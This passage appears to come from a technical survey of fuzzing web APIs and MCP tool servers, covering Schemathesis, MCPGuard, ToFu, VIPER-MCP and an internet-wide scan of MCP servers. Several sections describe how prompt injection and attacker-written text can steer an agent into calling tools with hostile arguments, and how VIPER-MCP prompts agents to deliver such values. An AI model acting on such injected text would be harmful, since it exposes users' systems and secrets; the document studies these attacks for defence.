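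*QuickREST* (Karlsson, Čaušević and Sundmark, 2019) uses a web service's OpenAPI description both to generate requests and to check the responses. It checks that the server doesn't return a 500 error, that the response body has the documented structure, and that the description lists the returned status code. The last two checks can fail even when nothing has crashed.

Such a failure may mean that the description is wrong, not the service. Karlsson and colleagues found several incomplete descriptions in an industrial system at the engineering company ABB. One parameter was documented as a list of strings, but the service accepted only identifiers in a particular format. The tool couldn't detect this mismatch by itself because the rejections looked like ordinary responses to bad input. The researchers identified it from the server's logs.

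Schemathesis goes further in both directions. Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo (2021), in *Deriving Semantics-Aware Fuzzers from Web API Schemas*, explain how it converts a JSON Schema into a generator. A simple schema translates directly:

```
{"type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 10}
→ generate integers from 0 to 10
```

Schemas with overlapping conditions are harder to generate inputs from. A naive generator would produce random values and discard most of them, so Schemathesis first rewrites the schema into a simpler one with the same meaning.

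The checks come from the OpenAPI description and from general rules for web services. For example, a request to read a record should fail after a successful request to delete it. To look for leaks of private data, a tester can have one user create a private record and a second user try to read it. Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo note that people typically adapt this check to each service.

The developers of Schemathesis evaluated it themselves on 16 open-source services, running it 30 times on each, and counted 755 defects. Only 111 were server errors, so a fuzzer that looked only for those would have missed 85% of the total. Another 436 were unexpected status codes, and most of the rest were responses with the wrong content type or structure. The developers accept that a more permissive schema would make some of the defects disappear, but they argue that a mismatch between a service and its schema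 is still a bug. They also report the defects by type, which a reviewer who disagrees would need.

### Choosing between valid and invalid inputs

Schema-valid inputs get past validation and exercise the program's logic, while schema-invalid inputs test whether validation works. A fuzzer has to keep track of which kind it sent, because a success response is normally the expected result after a valid request and a fault after an invalid one.

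To show the effect of relying on one kind of value, Karlsson and colleagues sent 3,000 requests per setting to a GitLab function with a known bug. The settings were strings of arbitrary characters, strings of letters and digits, and a mixture of both.

| Strings sent | Item created (201) | Request rejected (400) | Server error (500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary characters only | 0.0% | 83.6% | 16.4% |
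| Letters and digits only | 86.5% | 13.5% | 0.0% |
| Half of each | 15.7% | 71.0% | 13.3% |
| 10% arbitrary, 90% letters and digits | 63.0% | 31.8% | 5.2% |

Arbitrary strings triggered the bug but never created anything, so they did not test the function's normal behavior. Strings of letters and digits tested that behavior but did not trigger the bug. Only mixtures of the two produced all three responses. With an even mixture, far fewer than half the requests succeeded, probably because one bad value can make a request with several fields fail.

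Arbitrary values don't always find bugs more often. Karlsson and colleagues ran batches of 100 tests on another GitLab bug, which involved an integer. The batches caught it 93.3% of the time with natural numbers and 60.0% of the time when negative numbers were also allowed.

The most informative invalid inputs are nearly valid. Schemathesis produces them by altering the schema and generating inputs from the altered version. It can, for instance, generate a value that has the right type but breaks one of the schema's other conditions. If the service accepts that value, the tester knows which condition the service failed to enforce. The fuzzer Pythia triggered one GitLab bug with a malformed title in an otherwise correct request to open an issue. Requests with a broken overall structure or a nonexistent project didn't trigger the bug, because GitLab rejected them before reaching the faulty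 code.

The program may still reject some schema-valid inputs, because schemas often leave out rules such as "the end date must follow the start date", and OpenAPI cannot express some of these rules.

### How the fuzzers compare

Many of the comparisons between REST fuzzers come from the people who develop them. *Web Fuzzing Commons, Dataset, Guidelines and Evaluations to Support Experimentation* (Sahin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include developers of four widely used fuzzers, refers readers who want an unbiased ranking to two independent studies.

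*Automated Test Generation for REST APIs* (Kim, Xin and colleagues, 2022) ran ten fuzzers on 20 open-source services, with ten one-hour runs each. The table gives averages for six of the fuzzers. A failure point is the place in the code where an error arose, and several errors can share the same one.

| Fuzzer | Lines of code covered | Unique server errors | Failure points |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoMaster, with source code | 52.8% | 33.3 | 6.4 |
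| EvoMaster, without source code | 45.4% | 16.4 | 3.3 |
| Schemathesis | 43.0% | 14.2 | 2.8 |
| Tcases | 37.2% | 18.5 | 3.5 |
| RESTler | 35.4% | 15.1 | 2.1 |
| APIFuzzer | 32.2% | 6.9 | 2.2 |

Access to source code helped the fuzzers a great deal. Among those without it, the ranking depends on the measure. Tcases found more errors than EvoMaster but covered less code. The tested versions date from 2022 or earlier, so the ranking may have changed.

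Even the best fuzzer left nearly half the code untested. Kim and colleagues attribute this mainly to the fuzzers' failure to produce acceptable values, but also to missed dependencies between requests and descriptions that didn't match the service. One service required an email address containing an "@", and no fuzzer produced one in 24 hours. Coverage stopped rising early on services with rules like this. The missing information was sometimes in the parameter descriptions. Kim and colleagues wrote a simple program to search these for suggested values, and it found some for 934 of 2,923 parameters in two services.

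*Open Problems in Fuzzing RESTful APIs* (2022) reports a similar limit. It compared seven fuzzers on 19 services, and no fuzzer without access to the code covered more than 60% of lines on average. EvoMaster also performed best in this study, but its developers ran it.

The other independent study, *REST API Testing in DevOps* (Sartaj, Ali and Gjøby, 2024), ran five fuzzers on a healthcare system that Oslo's health department was developing with industry partners. It covered 120 endpoints over 14 releases. More than 70% of each fuzzer's tests found no failure. EvoMaster alone triggered 13,441 server errors in one release, but after removing duplicates, the study found 18 potential faults across all five fuzzers and all 14 releases. A high error count is therefore poor evidence of how much is wrong with a system.

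A low error count can also make a system look more robust than it is. Schemathesis triggered 31 server errors in the first release and 3,385 in the second. Sartaj and colleagues attribute the jump mainly to a change in the test environment. In the first release, 99% of Schemathesis's requests came back with status codes in the 400s, so hardly any reached the system's main functions.

Server errors also differ in importance. Sahin and colleagues note that many reflect only incomplete input validation, while a security fault may produce no error. Most real services require a login on every request, but the experiments they ran in 2025 gave none of the fuzzers login details. In later experiments on 56 services, they gave all four fuzzers login details in a common format and counted all 52 types of fault that the fuzzers can detect.

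### What carries over to agents

Most tool definitions use JSON Schema, so a tester can generate tool arguments much as Schemathesis generates web requests. ToFu, the tool fuzzer from the earlier sections, sends such schema-valid arguments directly to tools. The email example suggests that it also helps to read a tool's description, which often indicates what a sensible value looks like.

Dependencies between producers and consumers also exist between agent tools. An MCP server that returns a shopping basket number for use in later calls creates the same relationship as a blog service that returns a post's identifier. Wu and colleagues' ChainFuzzer looks for such links between an agent's tools, but they are harder to find than in ordinary APIs. WuppieFuzz relies on similar names, and OpenAPI descriptions list the fields in each response. An agent's tool may instead return ordinary text, and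 the model can copy any phrase from it into any later argument, so matching names would miss the link.

The biggest difference is that RESTler controls exactly what it sends, while in an agent the model generates the call, which varies between runs. Dropping a sequence once the server has refused it, as RESTler does, is therefore unreliable for testing agents. If a model makes a dangerous call in 10% of runs, ten runs will miss it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and a fuzzer that stopped after the first refusal would miss it 90% of the time.

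Testing an agent is also much slower than testing a tool directly. WuppieFuzz sent up to 150,000 requests to Petstore in ten minutes, the time Mao and colleagues allowed for a single attack on an agent. Methods that need huge numbers of attempts, such as changing random bytes, are therefore practical for testing tools but rarely for testing the agent as a whole.

An agent's worst failures seldom produce anything like a 500 error, so the API checks that transfer best to agents are those that test a property, such as whether a second user can read the first user's private record. A tester could set up the same two users for an agent, but would still have to decide what each may see.

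## Checking that the declared schema is enforced

A fuzzer that builds inputs from a schema uses it as a guide to what the program should accept. But the program may follow different rules, because someone had to turn the schema into code, and any documented limit left out of that code isn't enforced.

### How a constraint goes missing

According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the authoritative version of every MCP message format is defined in a TypeScript file, which a program converts into a JSON Schema for automated tools. MCP's rules about behavior, such as when a server may send a certain request, are written in English prose.

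Many developers rely on an official library (a software development kit, or SDK) to parse and check messages before their own code receives them. The library's maintainers have to translate the specification into code, and the Model Context Protocol project, in a proposal on conformance testing, calls every translation "an opportunity for drift". Tests that could catch the drift come later, if at all, and sometimes reveal that two supposedly compliant libraries disagree.

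Automatic translation can go wrong too. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that, until July 2026, a setting in the program that generated MCP's JSON Schema wrongly limited some `minimum`, `maximum` and `default` fields to integers. A tester who relied on that schema could have reported a fault in a correct library.

Sun and colleagues describe two ways in which libraries lose constraints. A library may keep a field's type but drop its limits, so a field limited to numbers between 0 and 1 accepts any number. Or it may fill in a default when a required field is missing. The developer's code then receives a complete object, with no sign that the sender violated the schema.

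Clients and servers built on the library also lack the check unless their developers add it. Many developers won't, because they can reasonably expect the library to do it.

### How MCPGuard looks for gaps

MCPGuard, the tool that Sun and colleagues built, searches for conformance gaps, which are constraints that the specification declares but the library doesn't enforce. For a library *I*:

Gap(*I*) = (*C*ₛ \ *V*) ∪ (*C*_b \ *V*)

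Here *C*ₛ is the set of structural constraints in the JSON Schema, *C*_b the set of behavioral rules in the prose, and *V* the set of constraints the library enforces. The backslash removes the enforced constraints from each set, and ∪ combines what remains.

For the structural part, MCPGuard compares the schema with the library's data models without using a language model. The comparison covers six kinds of constraint: whether a field is required, its constant value, permitted values, numeric range, format and length.

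The `costPriority` field from the first section illustrates this check. An MCP server can ask the client's model to generate text, which is called sampling, and `costPriority` indicates how much cost should matter in choosing the model.

1. MCPGuard reads the schema and records that `costPriority` has a permitted range of 0 to 1.
2. It reads the Python library's model of the same message. The field's type there is `float | None`, meaning a decimal number or nothing, with no upper or lower bound.
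3. The range has no counterpart in the code, so MCPGuard lists it as a candidate gap.
4. It builds a message with a `costPriority` of 1001.0 and gives it to the library's own validation code. The library accepts it, which confirms the gap.

If the library had rejected the value in step 4, MCPGuard would have dropped the candidate.

Prose rules are harder to compare with code. MCPGuard collected 485 of them by searching for words such as "MUST", which mark requirements in technical standards. For each rule, it retrieves up to 4,000 characters of related code and asks GPT-5.5 three times whether the code omits the required check. It flags a violation only if at least two of the answers are yes. MCPGuard found no related code for about 30% of the rules in either library, so it couldn't audit them.

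One such rule concerns elicitation, in which a server asks the user for information through the client. If a client declares that it supports forms but not web links, the server must not send a link. The TypeScript function that MCPGuard retrieved checked only whether the client supported any kind of elicitation.

Most of the gaps that the language model flagged were not real. Only 5 of 39 behavioral candidates survived further checking, compared with 27 of 44 structural ones. In one rejected case, a function seemed to accept requests before the client and server had finished connecting, but when MCPGuard ran a real session, another layer of the library refused the request. A reviewer should therefore give little weight to gaps that a model found by reading code if nobody has tested them.

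Sun and colleagues reproduced all 27 structural gaps with tests. For the five behavioral gaps, they reviewed the full source code and ran tests where they could. The libraries' developers also reproduced and confirmed the findings.

### What MCPGuard found

The study tested version 1.26.0 of the Python library and version 1.29.0 of the TypeScript library against the November 2025 specification.

| Constraint not enforced | Python | TypeScript |
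|---|---|---|
| Required field | 1 | 2 |
| Numeric range | 3 | 0 |
| Format of a web address or other identifier (URI) | 3 | 12 |
| Format of a URI template | 2 | 2 |
| Encoding of binary data | 2 | 0 |
| Behavioral rule | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **13** | **19** |

Seven gaps appear in both libraries, so the 32 findings concern 25 different constraints. Testing one library gives poor evidence about another, because the TypeScript library enforced the numeric ranges that the Python library missed, and the Python library checked many of the URIs that the TypeScript library accepted as ordinary strings.

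Of the 27 structural findings, 21 concern formats, and these are debatable. The JSON Schema standard treats format labels as annotations by default (see the first section), so a library that ignores them may be following the standard correctly while letting through values that MCP's designers didn't intend. The other six findings, about required fields and ranges, don't have this ambiguity.

Both libraries still passed all 42 applicable checks in MCP's official conformance suite and every required check in a suite from Yaw Labs. Neither suite exposed any of the 32 gaps. Both suites exchange mostly valid messages with a running server. A test client that uses the same library as the server can also hide a gap, because the library may block a malformed message before sending it.

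A pass rate depends heavily on which tests count. The Model Context Protocol project requires a 100% pass rate for its top tier of libraries and 80% for the second. It excludes several kinds of test, including skipped tests, tests of experimental features and tests whose correctness is disputed. A library's client and server results can also differ widely. In an August 2026 audit, the PHP library passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests, mostly because of authorization failures, according to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*.

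To see whether the gaps reached deployed software, Sun and colleagues tested 32 public servers written in TypeScript, from providers including Adobe, Google and Microsoft. They used a plain web client that wouldn't block malformed values. All 32 servers accepted a malformed website address and a malformed icon address in the opening handshake and completed it. A third test sent a malformed identifier for a resource, such as a file the server offers. Of the 21 servers that supported this request, 15 rejected the identifier, five looked it up and found nothing, and one accepted it.

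The handshake results are what one would expect if the servers inherited the library's gaps, though an outside test can't show which code was responsible. The resource results suggest that many servers do check values they are about to use.

A server can accept values that its schema forbids without being exploitable. A cost priority of 1001.0 might only distort the choice of model. A malformed web address is harmless if the server only stores it, but could matter if other code displays or fetches it. To show a security flaw, a tester has to trace the value to an operation where it does harm. A server that enforces its schema can still have such flaws, as the file-reading example showed.

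### Testing servers on the public internet

MCPGuard starts from the libraries, whereas *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) looks for vulnerabilities directly in deployed servers. In four rounds during July 2026, Padilla searched eleven sources, including package registries and internet-wide scans, and confirmed 640 MCP servers. Padilla then ran a testing program called Corvus on 414 of them. Its 34 modules cover ten categories of vulnerability, but Padilla didn't run the denial-of-service tests, which could have disrupted the servers.

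| Finding | Servers (of 414) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weak authentication | 380 | 91.8% |
| Accepts malformed protocol messages | 52 | 12.6% |
| Tool poisoning | 47 | 11.4% |
| Command injection, where an argument can alter a command or database query | 38 | 9.2% |
| Schema bypass, where input reaches code without validation | 31 | 7.5% |
| Server can be made to contact an address the caller chooses | 29 | 7.0% |
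| Manipulated resource addresses | 24 | 5.8% |
| Prompt injection through tool output | 22 | 5.3% |
| Exposed access tokens | 18 | 4.3% |
| Signs of supply-chain risk | 14 | 3.4% |

The first figure, 91.8%, counts servers without OAuth, a standard way of authorizing access, but some of those used API keys or fixed tokens instead. In the third round, 106 of 464 servers (23%) exposed tools without requiring any credentials. Padilla also excluded servers that returned an authentication error on first contact. This removed many of the better-protected servers from the sample, so the 91.8% is probably too high for MCP servers in general.

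The other rows are estimates. Corvus relies on signs such as unusual delays and changes in the length of a response, and Padilla hasn't yet measured how often it is wrong. In one published case, a server took 11.9 seconds to respond when told to fetch an address inside its cloud provider's network, against a baseline of 0.3 seconds. Padilla concluded that the server could reach the address. But a failed connection can also cause a long delay, so the timing alone doesn't prove that it could.

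The most reliable number is the 68 vulnerabilities that Padilla checked by hand and reported to maintainers, although a single researcher did all the checking. Repeating the study on the same servers would be difficult because 193 of the 464 servers confirmed on July 21 were gone three days later. A server's disappearance doesn't show that anyone fixed it.

Padilla doesn't report asking operators for permission. Padilla defends the tests on the grounds that the servers were publicly reachable without a login and that the tests did as little as possible. Padilla limited simultaneous connections, tried no credentials, kept no user data and gave maintainers 90 days before publishing. These limits reduce the risk of harm, but an operator who leaves a server open hasn't agreed to a test. Some of the tests went well beyond reading public information, including one that made a database return extra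 rows. Testers using these methods should get the operator's consent or run a private copy of the server.

### What changed in July 2026

Both studies largely describe MCP as it worked before the revision of July 28, 2026. Sun and colleagues finished their experiments on July 10, and Padilla's last round was on July 24. The revision ended sessions and removed the opening handshake, so a server can no longer rely on an earlier message to know which protocol version or features a client supports.

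Some of that work now falls to server developers. When a tool needed the user to confirm something partway through a call, the server used to send its own request over an open connection. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server instead returns its question, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. The server can also give the client saved state to send back, so the server doesn't have to store anything. A hostile client could alter that state, so the server must treat it as attacker-controlled.

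The specification's requirements translate readily into tests:

| What the server checks | Strength of the rule | A simple test |
|---|---|---|
| The request gives its protocol version and the client's capabilities | Must | Leave one out |
| Nobody has altered the saved state | Must, if it affects authorization, access to resources or business logic | Change the state before returning it |
| The saved state belongs to this user and request, and hasn't expired | Should | Return it from another account, with another request or too late |
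| Nobody has already used state meant for one use | Must | Return it twice |
| The caller may use an identifier, such as a shopping basket number | Should, on servers with logins | Use one test account's identifier from another |
| Values in the web headers match those in the message body | Must | Put different values in each |

State can pass the second and third checks and still fail the fourth, because genuine, current state from the right party can arrive twice. The server therefore has to keep its own record of what it has accepted.

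On a server without logins, anyone who has an identifier can use it. The Model Context Protocol project advises making identifiers hard to guess and limiting how long they last. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) argues that the revised specification moves enforcement from the protocol to developers, and that an attacker could use prompt injection to steal or plant an identifier. This is a danger on servers that have no logins or don't check that the caller owns the identifier, but a server that checks on every call will reject a stolen identifier sent from another account.

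A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can now have clients copy chosen arguments, as well as the tool's name, into the headers that gateways use to route or limit requests. Earlier versions of MCP didn't require these headers to match the request body, so the protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) advises gateways that enforce policy based on these headers to reject requests from those versions. A tester should send requests with an old version number, as well as requests whose headers don't match the body.

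The revision does forbid servers from asking the client for anything except while handling one of the client's requests. Previously, this limit was only a recommendation. The revision also deprecates sampling, the feature that uses `costPriority`, although sampling will keep working for at least a year. Because old and new versions of MCP will coexist for some time, a tester should record the protocol and library versions used for each result.

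Library updates can also change test results. According to Model Context Protocol's *Migration Guide*, version 2 of the Python library changes how the low-level server interface reports an exception inside a tool. The client now receives a protocol error instead of a result marked as an error. A test that counts only marked results would miss these failures. The model may not receive them either, because MCP recommends that clients pass tool errors to the model but makes passing protocol errors optional.

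## Testing tools directly with adversarial arguments

A tool call can satisfy every rule in its schema and still do harm. For example, a file-reading tool might open a file outside its workspace. Testers can find such faults by calling the tool directly, without the model, using hostile arguments and checking what the tool does. The aim is to learn whether the tool is safe whatever arguments it receives.

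### Why test a tool without the model

A model often writes a tool's arguments after reading untrusted text. *CVE-2025-52573 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in an MCP server that controls a simulated iPhone. The server's tool for tapping the screen put the tap's coordinates and duration, along with a device identifier, into a command line without checking them. Special characters in any of these values could make the host run a different command. The entry lists prompt injection as one way an attacker could insert such characters.

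Pluto Security's *Vicious Circle* describes a similar flaw in the official MCP server of CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software. One tool had a file name parameter, but its schema accepted any string. The server pasted this string into a script that CircleCI ran with access to the customer's secrets. Pluto Security found the flaw by looking for unrestricted strings in the schemas and tracing where each one went. To prove it safely, the company ran the published server against an imitation of CircleCI's API that saved the script instead of running it.

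The caller doesn't have to be a model. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* points out that an MCP server is a web API that accepts requests from any client that can send them. One setup in CircleCI's documentation required no login, so an attacker could have bypassed even a cautious model and called the vulnerable tool directly over the network.

Orchestrators don't necessarily block adversarial arguments either. In all six orchestration frameworks that Ananto and colleagues tested, an attacker's text could become a tool call with arguments the attacker chose. They conclude that tools must check arguments themselves, because a value that comes through the model can't be assumed trustworthy.

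Ananto and colleagues treat it as a separate question whether an attacker could get the model to send the value. A tool's developer can therefore use a direct test to find out what to fix, but the result doesn't show an agent's operator how likely an attack is to succeed.

### How ToFu tests a tool

ToFu starts from each argument and works out which security rules its description implies, whereas many scanners start from a list of known weaknesses and look for tools that match. A description that helps a model use a tool correctly also helps a tester recognise incorrect behaviour.

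ToFu has 74 security checks, which Ananto and colleagues call sanitizers. They write each check as:

*S* = ⟨*A*, *G*, *O*, *I*⟩

*A* specifies which arguments the check applies to, *G* the kinds of hostile value to try, *O* the property that should hold, and *I* what ToFu must observe to decide whether it held. For a file path, the hostile values include paths that lead out of the workspace, the property is that every file the tool opens lies inside the workspace, and ToFu observes the tool's file operations. Most of the checks correspond to entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software flaw.

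One of Ananto and colleagues' examples is a tool that takes screenshots of webpages. ToFu tested it as follows:

1. **Read the metadata.** The tool has twelve arguments. One of them, `url`, is a required string, and its description calls it the address of the webpage to capture. The server itself checks only that the string has the form of a web address.
2. **Choose the checks.** A language model, GPT-4.1, read the tool's name, description and schema and chose eight checks for `url`. It also decided that the tool should return an error for any address that fails one of them.
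3. **Create seeds.** The model adapted hostile values from a stored collection to fit the tool's schema. This produced nine seeds, close to the average of about 11 per tool.
4. **Fuzz the tool.** ToFu uses Atheris, Google's fuzzer for Python, to alter the seeds and call the tool. It keeps inputs that reach new code and alters them further. Each tool gets 60 seconds, enough for about 2,600 calls at the median speed.
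5. **Look for violations.** One address pointed to a file on the server's own disk. The tool returned a picture of the file and a message reporting success, so ToFu recorded a violation. Ananto and colleagues then reproduced it by hand.

The only sign that the tool should have refused was the word "webpage" in the description.

ToFu uses the model only in steps 2 and 3, so it can make thousands of calls to a tool with only a few requests to the model. The calls are meant to be schema-valid, but ToFu also prompts the model for a few seeds with the wrong type to test how the tool handles them.

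### The two oracles

ToFu can detect a violation by observing what the tool does or by noticing that the tool accepted something it should have refused.

The observation oracle relies on the recorders described earlier, of which ToFu has 21. Ananto and colleagues define it as:

*O*(*τ*(*T*, *x*, *I*)) = 1 if the run violates the property, and 0 otherwise

Here *T* is the tool, *x* the input, *I* the set of recorders the check needs, and *τ* the resulting log. If a tool opens a file outside its workspace, the result is 1 even if the tool then returns normally.

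The acceptance oracle works on tools that ToFu can't see inside, including all those written in JavaScript. It reports a violation when:

*V*(*x*) ∧ ¬Reject(*T*(*x*), *E*)

*V*(*x*) means that the check considers the input invalid or malicious. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". *E* is any side effect that ToFu observed. In words, the input was bad and the tool didn't reject it.

Tools reject invalid input in different ways. Under the MCP specification, a server reports invalid input, such as a wrongly formatted date, in a result marked as an error (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Some tools return an empty list instead. For each check of this kind, the model therefore chooses one of three rules: the tool must raise an error, it may return one of a few listed harmless values, or it may accept the input, which suits tools meant to process arbitrary text.

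The model's choice of rule affects what ToFu reports, even though, as Ananto and colleagues stress, the model never judges whether an individual run revealed a bug. If it wrongly decides that a tool may accept hostile input, ToFu will report nothing for that check, however the tool behaves. If it wrongly requires an error, ToFu will report harmless behaviour as a candidate bug.

### What ToFu found

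Most of the servers that Ananto and colleagues started with never reached the final test.

| Stage | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Records in MCPCorpus, a public dataset of MCP projects | 13,875 |
| On GitHub with at least ten stars, not archived, not a client, duplicates removed | 2,222 |
| Written in Python or JavaScript | 1,847 |
| At least one tool found in the code | 1,404 |
| Installed, started and listed its tools | 482 |
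| ToFu ran at least one tool call | 417 |
| At least one call with an adversarial input succeeded | 273 |

ToFu reported 508 candidate bugs in 147 of the 273 servers. Ananto and colleagues reproduced the candidates and read the code. They rejected 103, about one in five, as harmless and removed 152 duplicates, which left 253 bugs in 118 servers.

The 118 servers are 43% of the 273, but this share is probably too high for MCP servers in general, because the 273 exclude any server whose tools rejected every hostile input. The 118 are 28% of the 417 servers where ToFu ran at least one tool.

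The number of affected tools, by contrast, is probably too low. The bugs affect 343 of the 3,405 tools in the code of the 273 servers, or about 10%, but ToFu executed only about 1,500 of those tools in a full run, and the 10% figure counts the rest as bug-free. Among the tools that ran, about 23% were affected.

| Type of bug | Number | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | Returns markup from its input without making it safe to display |
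| Path traversal | 64 | Reads or writes a file outside the permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | Writes text with line breaks to a log, so that one entry can look like several |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | Contacts an address that should be off limits, such as one on a private network |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | Reads a sensitive file and sends its contents elsewhere |
| Command injection | 3 | Runs part of an argument as a command |
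| Leftover temporary file | 1 | Fails to delete a file after the call |

Many of the reflected output and log injection bugs, which make up 68% of the total, may do little harm. Reflected markup is dangerous mainly when a browser displays it, but a tool's output usually goes to a model. Ananto and colleagues class log injection as low impact if the log contains only debugging or error messages. The 79 cases of path traversal, request forgery, exfiltration and command injection better indicate how often a hostile argument could cause serious damage.

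Ananto and colleagues added the check for reflected output during development, after a run revealed bugs that no existing check covered. If that run used the same 273 servers, the largest category in the results comes from a check designed around bugs already seen in those servers.

### How far the results depend on the set-up

ToFu found 231 of the 253 bugs within the 60-second limit, and the other 22 took between 111 seconds and 70 minutes. However, only 34 servers had a 24-hour run, so the others may contain bugs that take longer to find. Ananto and colleagues argue that the time limit matters less than whether testing reaches the tool's main code. Other methods flagged 88 servers that ToFu did not. In about 63% of these, the server failed to start, hung, or rejected every input before running its main code.

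Ananto and colleagues removed the parts of ToFu one at a time to measure the value of each. The counts below are of candidates before manual review.

| Version | All candidates | Path traversal | Reflected output and log injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ToFu, average of three runs | 430 | 101 | 279 |
| Seeds built by fixed rules, not by the model | 396 | 91 | 257 |
| Checks not chosen by the model | 311 | 0 | 301 |
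| No model at all | 293 | 0 | 289 |
| No seeds | 244 | 1 | 195 |

Ananto and colleagues note that ToFu still finds about two thirds of its bugs without a model. The figure is accurate but makes the model-free version look better than it is, because 289 of its 293 candidates are reflected output or log injection. It misses every path traversal, request forgery and command injection that the full version finds. The checks for reflected output and log injection run on every tool, while the others mostly depend on the model to identify a string as a path, an address or a command.

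Running all 74 checks on every tool is a poor substitute for having the model choose among them. It more than doubled the number of reports, and on tools that only this version flagged, over 90% of the reports were false. But it also found 13 real bugs that the normal version had missed. Five were in a WordPress server written in JavaScript, for which the model had chosen a check that works only in Python.

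Repeated runs found similar totals but not the same bugs. Three runs with identical settings and identical model output found 436, 428 and 427 candidates, but only 342 appeared in all three. Ananto and colleagues compare each pair of runs with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of bugs found by both runs by the number found by either:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The index ranged from 0.75 to 0.81. For example, if two runs find 430 bugs each and have an index of 0.78, they share about 377 bugs, and each finds about 53 that the other misses. If a bug disappears from the next 60-second run, the fuzzer may simply not have reached it. To check whether a particular bug is still there, a tester should replay the input that triggered it.

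### Confirming flaws through an agent

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) addresses whether an agent would deliver the hostile value, a question ToFu leaves open. The paper's tool, also called VIPER-MCP, searches in two phases for command injection, server-side request forgery and path traversal.

The first phase is static analysis, which examines source code without running it. VIPER-MCP uses CodeQL, a program for searching code, to trace paths from a tool's parameters to any of 367 sinks. It drops a path if the code makes the value safe along the way. It then identifies the tool each remaining path belongs to, because CodeQL's alert gives only a file and line number.

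In the second phase, VIPER-MCP connects an agent to a running copy of the server. A language model writes requests intended to make the agent call the suspect tool with a hostile argument, and recorders at the sinks show whether the argument's value reached them. VIPER-MCP gives each attempt two scores from 0 to 10, one for whether the agent called the right tool and one for how far the value travelled, and uses them to decide which requests to revise.

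In Sun and colleagues' case studies, the agent repeatedly replaced a suspicious argument with a harmless one before calling the tool. Testing a tool directly bypasses the agent, so it can find flaws that would be difficult to exploit through a model.

VIPER-MCP scanned 39,884 repositories and found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities. For each one, a request to an agent led to a visible effect on the test system, which is stronger evidence of danger than a ToFu finding. So far, 67 have received CVE identifiers from a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The low number doesn't show that the other repositories are safe, because VIPER-MCP covers only three kinds of flaw and has to get each server running to confirm one. It took an average of 15 minutes per server in a sample of 500.

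Sun and colleagues also compared VIPER-MCP with two other scanners. MCPSafetyScanner probes a running server with a team of AI agents. Cisco's scanner examines tool descriptions and settings, partly with a language model. The test used 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two security experts had judged free of such flaws.

| Scanner | Flagged, of 130 vulnerable servers | Flagged, of 130 benign servers |
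|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 120 | 0 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 | 56 |
| Cisco's scanner | 35 | 32 |

The two rival scanners did no better than guessing on these kinds of flaws. Cisco's scanner flagged vulnerable and benign servers at almost the same rate, and MCPSafetyScanner flagged more of the benign ones.

VIPER-MCP missed ten of the 130 vulnerable servers, or 7.7%. This result is less impressive than it looks, because VIPER-MCP had originally discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130. If it found all 67 again, it missed ten of the other 63, or 16%. Sun and colleagues attribute the misses to kinds of flaw that VIPER-MCP doesn't cover, such as SQL injection, in which an argument alters a database query.

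The results of the second phase depend heavily on the models involved. In a separate experiment with 25 pairings of five models, VIPER-MCP triggered a flaw in as few as 0 and as many as 88 vulnerable servers, depending on the pairing. The lowest counts came from a model that refused to write the test requests. A low count can therefore reflect the tester's model more than the safety of the servers, so a reviewer should ask which model wrote the tests.

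### Why scanners flag different servers

Ananto and colleagues ran five other methods on their 273 servers. ToolFuzz has an agent use each tool and looks for errors and wrong answers. CodeQL's standard security rules and Cisco's scanner examine code or descriptions without running the tools. The last method had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 review each tool once.

Two methods that flagged servers independently would still flag some of the same ones by chance. The last column of the table gives the estimated overlap, calculated as 118 × (servers flagged) / 273.

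| Method | Servers flagged | Also flagged by ToFu | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToFu, after manual review | 118 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 119 | 71 | 51 |
| CodeQL | 95 | 56 | 41 |
| ToolFuzz | 92 | 56 | 40 |
| VIPER-MCP, code analysis only | 48 | 36 | 21 |
| VIPER-MCP, confirmed through an agent | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Cisco's scanner | 46 | 23 | 20 |

VIPER-MCP's code analysis agrees with ToFu most closely, relative to chance. Cisco's scanner agrees with ToFu hardly more often than chance would predict, which is consistent with its poor performance in Sun and colleagues' comparison. Between them, the other methods flagged 198 of the 273 servers, and ToFu flagged eight that none of them did.

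The table can't show which method is best. Ananto and colleagues checked ToFu's findings by hand, while the other counts are the methods' own reports. The 273 servers are also those where ToFu got a successful call, which favours ToFu. Sun and colleagues' set of vulnerable servers favours VIPER-MCP in a similar way.

Much of the disagreement arises because the methods look for different things. On a server for Google Workspace, CodeQL raised 59 alerts and ToFu raised none. Most of CodeQL's alerts on servers like this concerned general coding practice, such as logging variables with sensitive names, rather than tool arguments. Some of the rules in Cisco's scanner match words in a tool's description that suggest a powerful ability, such as sending email, but a tool with such an ability can still check its inputs properly.

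Testing tools directly also requires access to the services they use. Only one of the Google Workspace server's tools succeeded in ToFu's tests, because the test machine had no Google account. Similarly, nearly every tool on the Sitecore server from the earlier sections failed at login. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged seven Sitecore tools from their code, four of them for inserting an identifier into a web path without sanitizing it. Confirming these findings by running the tools would require a working Sitecore system.

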